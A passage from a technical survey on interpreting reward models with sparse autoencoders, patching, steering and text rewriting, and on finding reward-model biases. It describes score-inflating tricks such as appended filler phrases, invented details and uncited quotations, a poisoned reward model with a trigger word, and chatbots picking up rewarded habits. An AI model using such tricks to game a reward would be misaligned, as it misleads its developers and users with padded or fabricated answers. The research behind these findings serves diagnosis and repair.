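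An SAE can reconstruct activations well but still account for little of the reward score. For example, the activation (10, 1) and the reward direction (0, 1) give a score of 1. If the SAE returns (10, 0), it loses only about 1% of the activation's squared length, but the score falls to 0. A study of a reward model should therefore report both the reconstruction error and the percentage of the score gap between two responses that the SAE's features explain. This percentage should be measured over many pairs of responses, because it is unstable when the true gap is close to zero.

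The formula covers only the last layer at the last token. A feature that responds to an apology in the first sentence affects the score only if later layers carry that information forward, and most studies train their SAEs on earlier layers, where the reward direction does not apply directly. For those cases, researchers replace w with the gradient g, which measures how fast the score changes as the activation at that layer and position moves. Removing feature i then changes the score by approximately

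−fᵢ(g · dᵢ).

This estimate is called attribution patching. At the last layer and last token, g equals w and the estimate matches the exact formula. Elsewhere it approximates a curved function with a straight line, so researchers have to confirm the most promising features by removing them.

### The first searches

The earliest experiments of this kind examined language models trained by reward, not reward models. In 2023, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained SAEs on small Pythia models (70 to 410 million parameters) before and after RLHF. In one experiment the reward came from a table that rated how positive or negative each word is, and in another it came from a classifier that recognised positive sentiment. The team trained two SAEs of different sizes on each model, kept the features that appeared in both, and used GPT-4 to describe them.

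In the 70-million-parameter model trained towards positive sentiment, GPT-4 described 21 of the 50 best-matched features as detecting opinions or reviews about films, compared with 13 in the original model. The increase fits the training goal, but the team thought it highly improbable that so many of the original model's features were really about films. All the sample texts were film reviews, so a feature for negative opinions in general would have looked like a feature for negative opinions of films. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* later trained probes on sparse features of RLHF-tuned models to estimate the feedback they had learned from. Both studies examine what a trained model learned from its reward, which can be less than what the reward model computes, or different from it.

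Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to a reward model. The model was based on GPT-J, which has about seven billion parameters, and trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. They trained a Gated SAE with about 32,000 features on each of six layers (2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20), using 125 million tokens of web text and dialogue.

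To find the features that mattered, they used the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest score gaps, out of about 160,000. They estimated every feature's effect with attribution patching, then removed the top 300 one at a time to measure their actual effects. They estimated that removing all 32,000 features individually would have taken about a hundred times as much compute.

Many of the features were easy to recognise. One responded to "I don't know", and removing it raised the score of one preferred response from 4.79 to 6.02. Others lowered the score for repeated text and for pieces of web addresses. The features that raised the score included one for "No problem!" after a "Thank you", and others for telling the user "You're right" and "I stand corrected". Riggs used these findings to write answers that should score too high, and many did. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to the statement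 that Paris is the capital of France raised its score, although the addition has no value to the reader.

The features explained only part of the score differences. Removing three concession features lowered the score of an answer that told the user they were right, but it still scored higher than the plain answer. Removing the five strongest web-address features did not close the score gap for answers with links. Riggs could not use the features for film titles and famous names to change scores in the expected way, though they had looked important. Choosing the 2,000 most lopsided pairs may also have hidden features that decide close comparisons, because such features might rarely appear in those pairs.

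One reader of the post objected that developers already find such habits without an SAE, by reading high-scoring answers and editing them. Riggs replied that an edit usually changes several things at once. For instance, shortening an answer also removes punctuation, and the SAE's features show this. That is a real advantage, but Riggs had not compared the two methods, so the objection still stands.

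The other objection was that the features looked too crude to fully explain the model's behavior. A reader counted phrases in the training data and found that "https://" appeared only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the preferred one in 199. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. These counts explain why the model would learn to penalize both phrases, but applying the penalties blindly would give the wrong answer in 17% of the "https://" pairs and 42% of the "I don't know" pairs. Other features may correct the crude ones in those cases. Running the same search on the exceptions would show whether they do.

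### Ranking features without using the score

Riggs and Brinkmann ranked features by their effect on the score. Comparing how active each feature is in preferred and rejected responses takes less compute, and Shi and colleagues did this for safety. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs, then trained an SAE three-quarters of the way through the layers. They trained the SAE first on 100 million tokens of web text and then on the last token of each sentence in the preference data, on the theory that the model's representation of that token captures the sentence's meaning.

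For each feature they computed

sᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ) / (aᵢ + bᵢ + C),

where aᵢ is the feature's total activation in preferred responses, bᵢ is its total in rejected ones, and C is the average of a + b across all features. C keeps rare features from dominating the list. With C = 100, a feature with totals of 3 and 0 scores only 0.03, whereas without C it would score 1. GPT-4o rated the top features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the team kept the 32 that it rated 5. The 100 features with the strongest contrasts received much higher ratings than 100 random ones, so the ranking does find features related to safety.

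The formula doesn't include the reward direction or the score, so some highly ranked features may have no effect on the score. The ranking is also sensitive to length. If preferred responses have six sentences on average and rejected ones have four, a feature that is equally active in every sentence gets a 50% higher total in the preferred group. Dividing each total by the number of sentences would remove this effect.

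There is some indirect evidence that the selected features matter. Shi and colleagues report that using them to guide changes to preference data can weaken or strengthen a reward model's safety judgements while mostly preserving its performance on ordinary chat.

A contrast can produce many small differences instead of a short list of features. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) ranked features by the difference in their average activation between two classes and found differences of only about 0.1, spread over many features. If a preference is spread this thinly, the top ten features describe it poorly, even if their labels are clear.

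### Putting the features inside the reward model

All these studies add an SAE to a finished network and accept some reconstruction error. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoided the error by building the SAE into the reward model, which they call SARM. They trained a TopK SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, using 50 million text sequences. They then discarded all later layers and the decoder, and attached a new scoring layer directly to the features:

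r = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_M v_M,

where vᵢ is a learned weight. Finally they trained the remaining layers and these weights on about 80,000 preference pairs while keeping the encoder frozen. The sum is now the score itself, with nothing left over.

The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2 with only half of its base model's layers, against 71.8 for an earlier Skywork model built on Llama 8B. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the result fell to 68.4. That version's reward score is also an exact sum over its units, but nobody would expect those units to be readable, so an exact sum is not enough to explain a score.

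The terms are harder to interpret than they look in the formula, for two reasons. The version built on Llama 8B has about 65,000 features and keeps up to 192 of them active, so a complete explanation of one score could have 192 parts. Preference training also changed the layers below the frozen encoder, so a feature may no longer respond to what it responded to in the original language model. To account for this, the team sensibly labelled the features after training, using text from another benchmark.

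Among the labelled features, "calculations and programming" had a weight of +0.00080 and "ethical considerations" +0.00071, while "derogatory and offensive" had −0.00083 and "harmful actions and advice" −0.00088. The signs are what one would hope for, but the sizes are almost equal. A feature's contribution to a score is its weight times its activation, so the weights alone do not show which feature matters most.

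Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, went further in reusing what a language model already represents, and did not fine-tune the model. They took public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, counted how often each feature was active in good and bad responses, and selected the 128 features most typical of each group. They then projected the hidden state onto the directions of these 256 features and trained a small neural network on the results, with about 1,000 labelled examples per task. The table shows accuracy with Gemma 2 9B for this method and three alternatives.

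| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF (%) | Red-Teaming (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projections onto the 256 selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| SAE feature activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| The whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions were only 1.4 to 2.9 points less accurate than the selected ones. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the hidden state, which contains so much relevant information that a few hundred random directions capture nearly all of it. This means the high accuracy is not evidence that the network relies on the concepts that the selected directions are labeled with. The result does support the idea that much of what a reward model needs is already present before preference training.

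Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions generalize better to new kinds of text than the whole hidden state does. When they used each version to filter training data for a chatbot, the sparse version scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher on all three tasks, but differences this small could easily change with another training run. SparseRM's small network also combines its 256 inputs nonlinearly, so its scores can't be traced through a simple sum as SARM's can.

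### Features that are unstable under rewording

A reward model's preference between responses may change when someone rewords them without changing their content. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), listed in the ICML 2026 conference programme, looks for the features involved. The study keeps each reward model fixed and changes the text, so its results do not show whether a feature would reappear if the model were retrained with a new seed.

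The study used two Skywork reward models, the safety-trained Beaver-7B, and a reward model that other researchers had deliberately trained on poisoned data. It started with pairs of answers that each model ranked correctly and altered them in one of three ways. In the first, GPT-4o paraphrased the words the score was most sensitive to until the ranking flipped. In the second, the team appended a phrase such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse answer and a warning to the better one. In the third, used only for the poisoned model, the team inserted the trigger word that model had learned.

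The researchers trained a Gated SAE on each model's activations and averaged each feature over the words of a response. Let uⱼ be the absolute difference in feature j between the two responses in a pair. Feature j is unstable if

|average of uⱼ on original pairs − average of uⱼ on altered pairs| > E,

where E is a chosen threshold. A second small network then tried to tell altered pairs from originals. For paraphrases of Anthropic's dialogues, it was right in 92% to 95% of cases when it read SAE features from layer 12, and in only 51% to 56% when it read the raw activations.

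Part of this large difference may come from the order of the calculations. The SAE applies its ReLU to every word before averaging, while the raw version averages first. If two words have the values 1 and −1 in some direction, their raw average is 0, the same as for two words at 0. With the ReLU first, the first pair averages 0.5 and the second still averages 0. An encoder with random weights would be a useful comparison, because it would keep this advantage without having learned any concepts. The classifier could also be recognising GPT-4o's style. Comparing against paraphrases that failed to flip the ranking would help to rule that out.

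Detecting the altered text was much easier than repairing the ranking. In the Llama-based Skywork model, suppressing the features that rose most restored the correct order in only 29.5% of paraphrased dialogue pairs. It also made the ranking wrong in 14.2% of the original pairs and lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 87.0% to 81.4%. A correction trained on the full set of features restored 20.5% of the paraphrased pairs and did little damage elsewhere. It restored 81.3% of the pairs altered with appended phrases. Suppression worked best on the poisoned model's trigger word, where it restored 95.1% of pairs.

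A few features can account for the effect of a single planted word, but the same method fails on most paraphrases. The features that mark a text as paraphrased are probably mostly different from those that flip its score. The conference abstract of *Preference Instability in Reward Models* presents reliance on brittle features as a hypothesis, which is appropriate given the evidence.

A feature can be unstable under rewording but stable across seeds, or the reverse. If every retrained model learned from the preference data to reward the phrase "helpful and safe", the corresponding feature would appear in all of them but would be unstable in this study's sense, because it depends on the wording. A feature for accuracy might survive any paraphrase but appear in only half of the retrained models.

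### Concepts in the preference data

Researchers can also skip the reward model and look for concepts in the preference data. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) does this with an SAE. A separate network first converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. The SAE splits the embeddings into features, and a selection step keeps those that best predict which response people preferred.

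An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, applied the method to six widely used datasets. In each, 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the preference signal that a model could predict from the embeddings. One such concept is whether a response has several paragraphs with headers. Some of the concepts could teach a chatbot bad habits, such as avoiding expressions of uncertainty or follow-up questions. The later version, *What's In My Human Feedback?*, covers seven datasets and again reports that a small number of readable features account for most of this signal.

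This claim measures the concepts against the embeddings, not against all of human preference. For example, if a predictor using whole embeddings picks the preferred response 65% of the time and one using ten concepts does so 62% of the time, the concepts recover 12 of the 15 percentage points that the embeddings gain over guessing (50%), or 80%. The rest of human preference, which neither predictor captures, could be noise or depend on things that the embeddings leave out, such as whether a proof is correct.

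Unlike the studies of reward models, this analysis uses no reward model, so a reward model's seed cannot affect the result, although the SAE's seed still can. If a concept strongly predicts the choices in a dataset, learning it helps every reward model trained on that dataset to fit those choices. We might therefore expect such concepts to return after retraining more reliably than concepts with no support in the data. The dislike of uncertainty fits this expectation, since all five reward models in *One Bias After Another* penalised hedging. However, they may have been trained on different data, so the match is only suggestive.

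A dataset may favor a concept that the reward model doesn't learn. If the dataset favors headers, for example, the model might instead use something that usually accompanies them, such as length, and predict the same choices almost as well. The model could also have a preference from pretraining that the dataset neither supports nor contradicts. Analyzing both the data and the model can separate these cases. A concept found in both probably comes from the data, while one found only in the model needs another explanation, which could be the training seed.

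### Choosing a model, a layer and a dictionary size

The studies of reward models differ in almost every design choice, which makes their features hard to compare.

| Study | Source of the activations for the SAE | Layer | Basis for ranking features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riggs and Brinkmann | Reward model on GPT-J | 2, 8, 12, 14, 16, 20 | Estimated effect on the score, then removal |
| Shi and colleagues | Reward models on Llama 3.2 | Three-quarters of the way | Activation in preferred and rejected responses |
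| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 language models | Halfway | Learned weight in the score; contrast for safety |
| Liu and colleagues | Public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 | 13, 31 or 15, depending on the model | How often a feature is active in good and bad responses |
| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | Four reward models | 12 | Change after rewording |

An SAE trained on the base model takes less work to obtain, since good ones are already public, and it has usually seen far more text. It also gives every reward model built on that base the same numbered list of features. A researcher with ten retrained models can look up feature 500 in each of them, without matching features across ten separate SAEs. But preference training changes the activations, so the SAE may reconstruct them badly or miss whatever the training added. Missing those additions matters most when they are what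 the researcher wants to study.

An SAE trained on the reward model fits its activations better, but has to be retrained for every new model, which adds randomness each time. The training text also matters. In most of their tests, Shi and colleagues got more useful safety features by continuing the SAE's training on preference data than by training on web text alone. A sensible way to choose an SAE for a given reward model is to measure how much of the score gap each kind explains on the same held-out pairs. If the base model's SAE does nearly as well, it is the better choice for comparing seeds, because its features keep the same numbers across them.

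The layer where an SAE works best may not be the one that best explains the score. Riggs and Brinkmann found that their SAEs on later layers were less readable and reconstructed the activations less well, and even layer 20 is only about 70% of the way through GPT-J. In the Skywork model that Nadaf examined, most of the score gap emerged after that depth. Most SAE studies therefore describe information that later layers have yet to combine into a score. SARM avoids this problem by removing the later layers, but this creates a new reward model, so its features do not explain other reward models. For an existing model, it makes sense to train SAEs on a middle layer and a late one and report how much of the score gap each explains.

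A larger dictionary can describe finer distinctions, but it may split one concept among several features. Riggs found separate features for "https", for slashes and for ".com". He also found one feature for repeated text and another for the punctuation after it. The directions of these last two had a cosine similarity of 0.14, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. In a space of about 4,000 dimensions, that is roughly nine times the typical size for two random directions.

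Splitting a concept into several features distorts any ranking of individual features. If a penalty of 1.0 for web addresses is divided equally among five features, each contributes 0.2 and ranks below an unrelated feature that contributes 0.3. Splitting also makes retrained models look less alike than they are, because one SAE may divide the concept into five features and another into three. Grouping features that respond to the same texts and measuring the group's effect reduces both problems.

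### Labels written by another model

Nobody can read examples for tens of thousands of features, so most studies ask a language model to write the labels. To check GPT-4o's judgment, Shi and colleagues had both GPT-4o and people rate 500 random features for relevance to safety on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings matched for more than 80% of the features and never differed by more than two points. This is good evidence that GPT-4o can judge whether a set of texts concerns safety, but weaker evidence about the features themselves, because GPT-4o and the people saw the same examples and would both be misled if those were unrepresentative.

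The top feature in that study shows that a label can identify the right topic and still mislead. The feature had a contrast score of +0.59, meaning it was more active in the preferred responses, which are supposed to be safer. But GPT-4o described it as capturing content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, and someone who saw only that label would probably guess that the feature lowers the reward. The feature may respond to answers that name a harm in order to reject it.

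SARM's labels have similar problems. The examples for the feature labeled "ethical considerations" include relevant advice not to ask for sensitive information by email, but also an ordinary closing line that invites further questions. The feature might respond to polite endings as much as to ethics. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* reports that a feature associated with words such as "think", "formula" and "must" also responded to common function words, and calls its interpretation suggestive.

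A feature's label is easier to trust if it predicts when the feature is active. Marks and colleagues had GPT-4 guess from each feature's description how active the feature would be on a given text, and measured how well the guesses correlated with the real values. For a reward model, the test should use new texts from more than one source, including some that appear to fit the label but should leave the feature inactive. To test the label "ethical considerations", for example, one could write some answers that discuss ethics without a polite ending and others that end politely without mentioning ethics. If the feature responds mainly to the second group, the label is wrong, even if the feature's reported weight in the score is correct.

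## Checking that a concept changes the score

A feature with an accurate label may still not affect the score. Preference training puts little pressure on a reward model to lose information inherited from its base model, such as which language a text is in. A probe can therefore detect such a concept almost perfectly even when the score doesn't depend on it.

Comparing the average scores of texts with and without a concept doesn't show whether the concept changes the score. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which negative texts also contain more typos. A reward model that penalises typos and ignores sentiment would still score the negative texts lower on average, so sentiment would appear to affect the score.

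To find out whether a concept affects the score, a researcher has to change the concept and see whether the score changes. Activation patching copies part of the model's internal activity from one response to another, steering adds or removes a direction in that activity, and rewriting changes the response's text.

### Attribution and activation patching

Each layer of the network has two components. The attention component moves information between positions in the text, and the MLP component processes each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, so the final hidden state is a sum, and the score is too:

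r = w · h₀ + (w · a₁ + w · m₁) + … + (w · a₃₂ + w · m₃₂) + b.

Here h₀ is the starting representation of the last token, and aᵢ and mᵢ are the outputs of the attention and MLP components in layer i. Attribution credits each component with its own term. This is quick because one run of the model per response gives all the terms.

However, attribution misses a component's effect on the score through later components. Suppose an early component detects an apology and records it along a direction perpendicular to w. A late component reads that record and subtracts 3 from the score. Attribution gives the early component 0 and the late one −3, although disabling either would remove the penalty.

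Activation patching includes these indirect effects. For a preferred and a rejected response, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on both responses and store every component's activations.
2. Run the preferred response again, but replace one component's activations with those stored from the rejected response.
3. Record the change in the score, then repeat for the next component.

Copying from the rejected response into the preferred one, which Nadaf calls noising, tests whether a component is necessary for the high score. Copying from the preferred response into the rejected one (denoising) tests whether the component is enough to raise a low score. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that detailed patching takes a lot of compute, because each measurement needs another complete run of the model. The patch carries over every difference between the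 two responses, so they should be a contrast pair when the goal is to study one concept.

When patching fails, it is typically because it creates a mixture of activations that the model would never produce by itself. The score may then change because the input has become meaningless. The *reward-lens* library checks for this by measuring how far a patched activation lies from the average for ordinary text, allowing for the normal spread in each direction. Its default threshold of 2 would suit a single number, but an ordinary activation with 4,096 numbers typically lies about 64 units away (the square root of 4,096), so the check as described would flag almost everything. A threshold taken from held-out ordinary text would work better.

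### Attribution against patching in two reward models

Nadaf ran attribution on about 695 preference pairs for each of two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. In the paper's ranking, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each type of prompt. Patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes per pair, and Nadaf compared patching with attribution on only the first pair of each type. The table shows the rank correlation between the size of a component's attribution and the size of its patching effect, where 1 means both methods rank the components identically.

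| Reward model | Helpfulness pair | Correctness pair | Safety pair | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

Attribution did not predict patching effects in any of the six cases. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the top three components by attribution were the last three MLPs, while the top three by patching were in the first two layers. Nadaf concludes that attribution is useful for exploration but can't support a causal claim. The apology example shows why this conclusion is sound, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. The p-value of 0.0002 for Skywork's helpfulness pair uses that pair's 64 components as the sample, so it isn't evidence about other pairs.

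The patching results also look odd, because the reported effects of late MLPs are close to zero. Apart from some rescaling by a final normalisation step, swapping the last MLP's output at the last token should change the score by the difference in its attribution, which was apparently 5.60 on the helpfulness pair. Nadaf explains the small effects by redundancy, meaning that parallel components make up for the one that patching disrupts, but no component comes after the last MLP to react to a change in its output.

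The more likely cause is how the library handles responses of different lengths. It copies activations only at positions that both texts have. The model computes the score at the last token of the preferred response. If the rejected response is shorter, that token keeps its own activations, so patching the last MLP has no effect on the score. If the rejected response is longer, that token receives an activation from the middle of the rejected response.

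Early components have the opposite problem. Swapping the first MLP changed the score by 30.31, although the average gap between preferred and rejected responses to helpfulness prompts is only 6.4. If the patch had only carried over the rejected response's faults, it probably would not have changed the score several times more than replacing the whole response would. More likely, it combined one text's words with information about another's.

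Pairs with the same number of tokens would avoid the mismatch in length. For instance, replacing "certainly" with "possibly" leaves every other word in the same position if the tokenizer splits both words into the same number of tokens. With a few dozen such pairs, a study could report how often attribution and patching disagree.

### Adding a direction

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes two popular ways to steer a model. Directional ablation is the removal step that *One Bias After Another* used on length and hedging. Activation addition changes the hidden state to

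h′ = h + αv,

where v is the concept's direction, with length 1, and α sets the size and sign of the push. If the model rewards the concept, a positive α should raise the score and a negative one should lower it.

The choice of layer matters because later layers have to process the change. In a study of language models' responses, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) added its vector at layer 40, with half the network still to come. The study computed the vector's direction from half of its 100 items and tested it on the other half. It also ran the test with α = 0 to measure any change caused by the set-up rather than the vector.

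Choosing the layer and α on the test prompts could easily overfit them and make a useless direction look effective. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) instead tried many combinations on a separate development set and kept the one that most increased the model's preference for the correct answer over the user's wrong suggestion.

Steering often fails as a test of whether a model uses a concept because the push is too large. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested this in a Llama and a Qwen language model. A push as large as the natural difference between activations had almost no effect at the tested layer, but the much larger push researchers normally use changed the answer in both models. The larger push may therefore show how a model reacts to unusual activations, which can differ from how it uses the concept in ordinary text.

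The same study compared the chosen direction with others of equal length. Llama responded only to the chosen one, but Qwen responded to several structured directions and, less strongly, to a random one. Comparing the chosen direction only with a random one would have made Qwen's result look more specific than it was. In a reward model, directions for unrelated concepts make a stricter comparison than random ones. A sensible first value for α in a reward model is the distance between the average activations of texts with and without the concept.

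Developers can also apply such edits permanently. *BiasReducer* (2026) changes only the reward direction, which has the same effect as changing the hidden state at the last layer. It learns which attributes a reward model is sensitive to, such as length and confidence, and how far to adjust the reward direction for each. For each new dataset, it selects the edits that matter most. One version improved results on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points, averaged over five reward models. These gains are good evidence that the edits help when used together, but weaker evidence that each edit changes only the attribute it is named after.

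### Straight lines at the last layer

Nadaf added six concept directions to Skywork's activations, scaled by a factor α between −2 and 2, and plotted the change in score against α. The plots were straight lines, which Nadaf calls a strong signal that Skywork represents the agreement concept as a linear direction. In the table, alignment is the cosine between the concept's direction and the reward direction, and slope is the change in score per unit of α.

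| Concept | Alignment | Slope | Slope divided by alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The last column is nearly constant, as it should be if the vectors went in at the last layer. The score after the push is

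w · (h + αv) + b = r + α(w · v).

This is a straight line in α with slope w · v. Because v has length 1, w · v equals the length of w times the alignment, so dividing the slope by the alignment gives the length of w for every concept. The final normalisation step and rounding can explain the small differences. The paper's appendix gives the last layer as the default and mentions no other layer for this test.

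The straight lines therefore follow from the formula for the score. A random direction would also produce a straight line, though usually a flatter one, so the lines are not evidence about how Skywork represents agreement. Adding the same vectors halfway through the network would be a real test, because the later layers could make the score change nonlinearly or cancel the vectors' effect.

The slopes show only that the example texts with each concept scored higher on average than those without it. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both have positive slopes. The texts with the concept may have been better or fuller answers in both the confidence and hedging sets. This could also explain why adding the confidence direction raised Skywork's score even though confident wording lowered it in Nadaf's text pairs.

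ArmoRM's slopes were only about 1% as large as Skywork's, but its scores also have a much smaller scale. For the helpfulness direction, dividing each model's slope by its typical score gap on helpfulness prompts gives about 0.13 for Skywork and 0.10 for ArmoRM, so most of the difference in slope for this concept comes from the difference in scale.

### Rewriting the text

Rewriting doesn't require access to the model's activations. A researcher takes real responses, has a language model add or remove the concept, and averages the change in score:

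effect = average of [r(x, response with the concept) − r(x, response without it)].

This test can confirm that the score depends on a concept in the text, whichever internal features are responsible. A probe or feature named after that concept still needs a separate test.

The typical failure is that the rewrite changes other things as well. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, even when they told it to change only one property. In one test, that property was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect the score. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6, and its score rose to −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and corrected the typos. Comparing the two scores suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, but the typos caused the whole difference.

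RATE has the language model rewrite the text a second time to restore the original property, then compares the two rewrites. The restored review started with a vowel again but had no typos. It scored −5.6, the same as the first rewrite, which gives the correct effect of zero.

The general calculation is similar. Let s be the part of the score that rewriting leaves alone, and let t be the effect of the concept. Let q be the effect of the original's quirks, such as typos, and let e₁ and e₂ be the effects of whatever the two rewrites put in their place. The scores are

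- original, with the concept: s + t + q
- first rewrite, without the concept: s + e₁
- second rewrite, with the concept restored: s + t + e₂.

Subtracting the first rewrite's score from the original's gives t + q − e₁, which includes the effect of the typos. Subtracting the first rewrite's score from the second's gives t + e₂ − e₁. If e₁ and e₂ are equal on average, they cancel when this difference is averaged over many texts, leaving t.

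RATE relies on two assumptions. First, the rewriter's side effects must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the concept. If GPT-4o lengthens a text to make it more complex and shortens it to make it simpler, the estimate still includes the effect of length. Second, the side effects must change the score by the same amount whether or not the text has the concept. This fails if, for example, typos lower the score of a formal answer more than that of a casual one. Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right average effect when both assumptions hold, but neither is guaranteed in practice.

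In the vowel test, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as the team added more typos, while the other two estimates moved further from the truth. The team also measured how much a review's length affects a sentiment classifier's score. This effect should be close to zero. Single and double rewrites both gave small effects, but simple averages were badly wrong when the longer reviews were also more positive.

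On real reward models, RATE found much smaller effects of length than simple averages did. The team suggests that length bias may be mostly an artefact of careless measurement. The company NCSOFT built one of these models to correct biases in an earlier reward model, including length bias. RATE suggests that the improvement was smaller than it first appeared and that the correction may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

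The method is cheap enough for routine use, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. If a rewriter changed only the target property, the scores after two rewrites would match the original scores. When Reber and colleagues checked this for sentiment with ArmoRM, the distribution of scores shifted, so a single rewrite would not have been reliable in that case.

Texts written by hand can avoid a rewriter's side effects, but there are usually too few of them. Nadaf used one to three pairs for each bias, and with two pairs the ratio of the average change to the standard deviation of the changes is very unstable. Changes of 1.0 and 1.2 give about 7.8, while changes of 1 and 5 give about 1.1, although their average is larger. The figures for sycophancy, −5.82 in Skywork and −11.92 in ArmoRM, come from two pairs each, so they don't show that ArmoRM penalises sycophancy more than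 Skywork does. Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs per bias.

### Automated searches for reward-model biases

Rewriting can also test concepts that nobody chose in advance, if a language model proposes them. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for properties that the reward model Skywork-V2-8B favours but Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, does not. Skywork-V2-8B led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time.

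The team wrote 20 topics, such as medical advice or requests for a how-to guide, and generated prompts for each. A language model compared high-scoring and low-scoring responses and suggested properties that might explain the difference. Another model then made small edits to existing responses to add each property. The search kept the properties that the reward model scored highest and the judge scored lowest, generated variations of them, and repeated the process. The final tests used new prompts and rewriting models from three companies.

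Seventeen candidates from seven topics reached the last test, and ten passed for both the reward model and the judge. One was putting three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search found it by accident, after a sampled response contained a typo and the language model began proposing variations on typing errors. Another was supporting an answer about a made-up event with an uncited quotation from a named official. The team followed up by testing invented details in general. Adding them raised the score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the version with more of them only 15.6% of the time.

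Some preferences depended heavily on the topic. Turning text into a list changed the score by an average of 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts but by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. A test on the broad mixture alone would have missed this preference.

The search compared original responses with single rewrites, so it lacks RATE's correction. Some of the originals came from a model with one billion parameters, and a stronger rewriter may have made other improvements while changing the concept. The judge preferred the originals, which makes general improvement less likely to be the whole explanation for the score change. Agreement between three rewriters also makes this less likely, but all three could share a habit such as correcting typos. A short program could insert the triple spaces without changing anything else.

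Wang and colleagues also looked for biases with SAE features, but this was less fruitful in their initial experiments. Their own search can also miss biases, because its first proposals can only be properties that appear in some of the sampled responses. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a similar search for biases in language models used as judges, again with separate steps for discovering and confirming them.

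*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to explain why one response scored higher than another, and tested each explanation with two edits. Adding the property named in the explanation to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower that score. Using both tests guards against a rewriter that improves every text it edits, which would tend to pass the first test and fail the second.

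Most explanations failed at least one of the two tests. Across three reward models, GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests 35% to 38% of the time, and those from the trained versions passed both 38% to 48% of the time. If any change in the right direction counts as a pass, edits with random effects would pass both tests about 25% of the time. So a plausible description of how two responses differ is often wrong about what changed the score.

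### A short checklist

- **Random-direction control.** Repeat any steering test with random directions and with directions for unrelated concepts, all of the same length, and report how many change the score as much as the chosen one.
- **Held-out prompts.** Choose the layer, the strength and the rewriting instructions on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another. Include at least one topic that played no part in those choices.
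- **Effect in standard deviations of the score.** Divide the average change by the standard deviation of the model's scores for ordinary responses to the same prompt.
- **Both signs.** Add the direction and subtract it, or add the concept to texts that lack it and remove it from texts that have it. If the score moves the same way in both cases, the intervention itself is probably responsible.

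## Comparing reward-model concepts with features in trained agents

A reward model that gives higher scores to invented details affects users only if the chatbot trained on those scores starts inventing details. Researchers who have confirmed that a concept changes the score therefore have reason to look for a corresponding feature in the trained agent. Here, "agent" means any system trained with reward, from chatbots to game-playing networks.

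### Presence, behaviour and direction

A reward-model concept can have a counterpart in the trained agent in several senses. The agent may represent the concept, so that a probe can detect it in the agent's activations. The agent's behaviour may have shifted towards what the reward model scores highly. The two networks may also represent the concept along the same direction, so that a direction found in one can be used to steer the other.

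A reward model and a chatbot trained with it can represent the same concept even if the reward had no effect on how the chatbot uses it. For example, if both were fine-tuned from the same base model, both will tend to inherit its representation of hedging. Probes would then find hedging in both, along similar directions, even if the reward model ignored it and the chatbot hedged as often as before. To learn what the reward changed, a researcher has to compare the chatbot with its own checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning. The base model is a poor substitute for that checkpoint because most chatbots also learn from example answers before reinforcement learning begins.

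"Using" a concept also means something different in each network. A reward model uses a concept if it changes the score, whereas a chatbot has no score and uses a concept if it changes which words come next. For example, a reward model can lower the score after an apology appears in the text, but a chatbot needs some activity before the apology that makes it more or less likely to write one. Two features could both deserve the label "apology" and still affect the output in these different ways.

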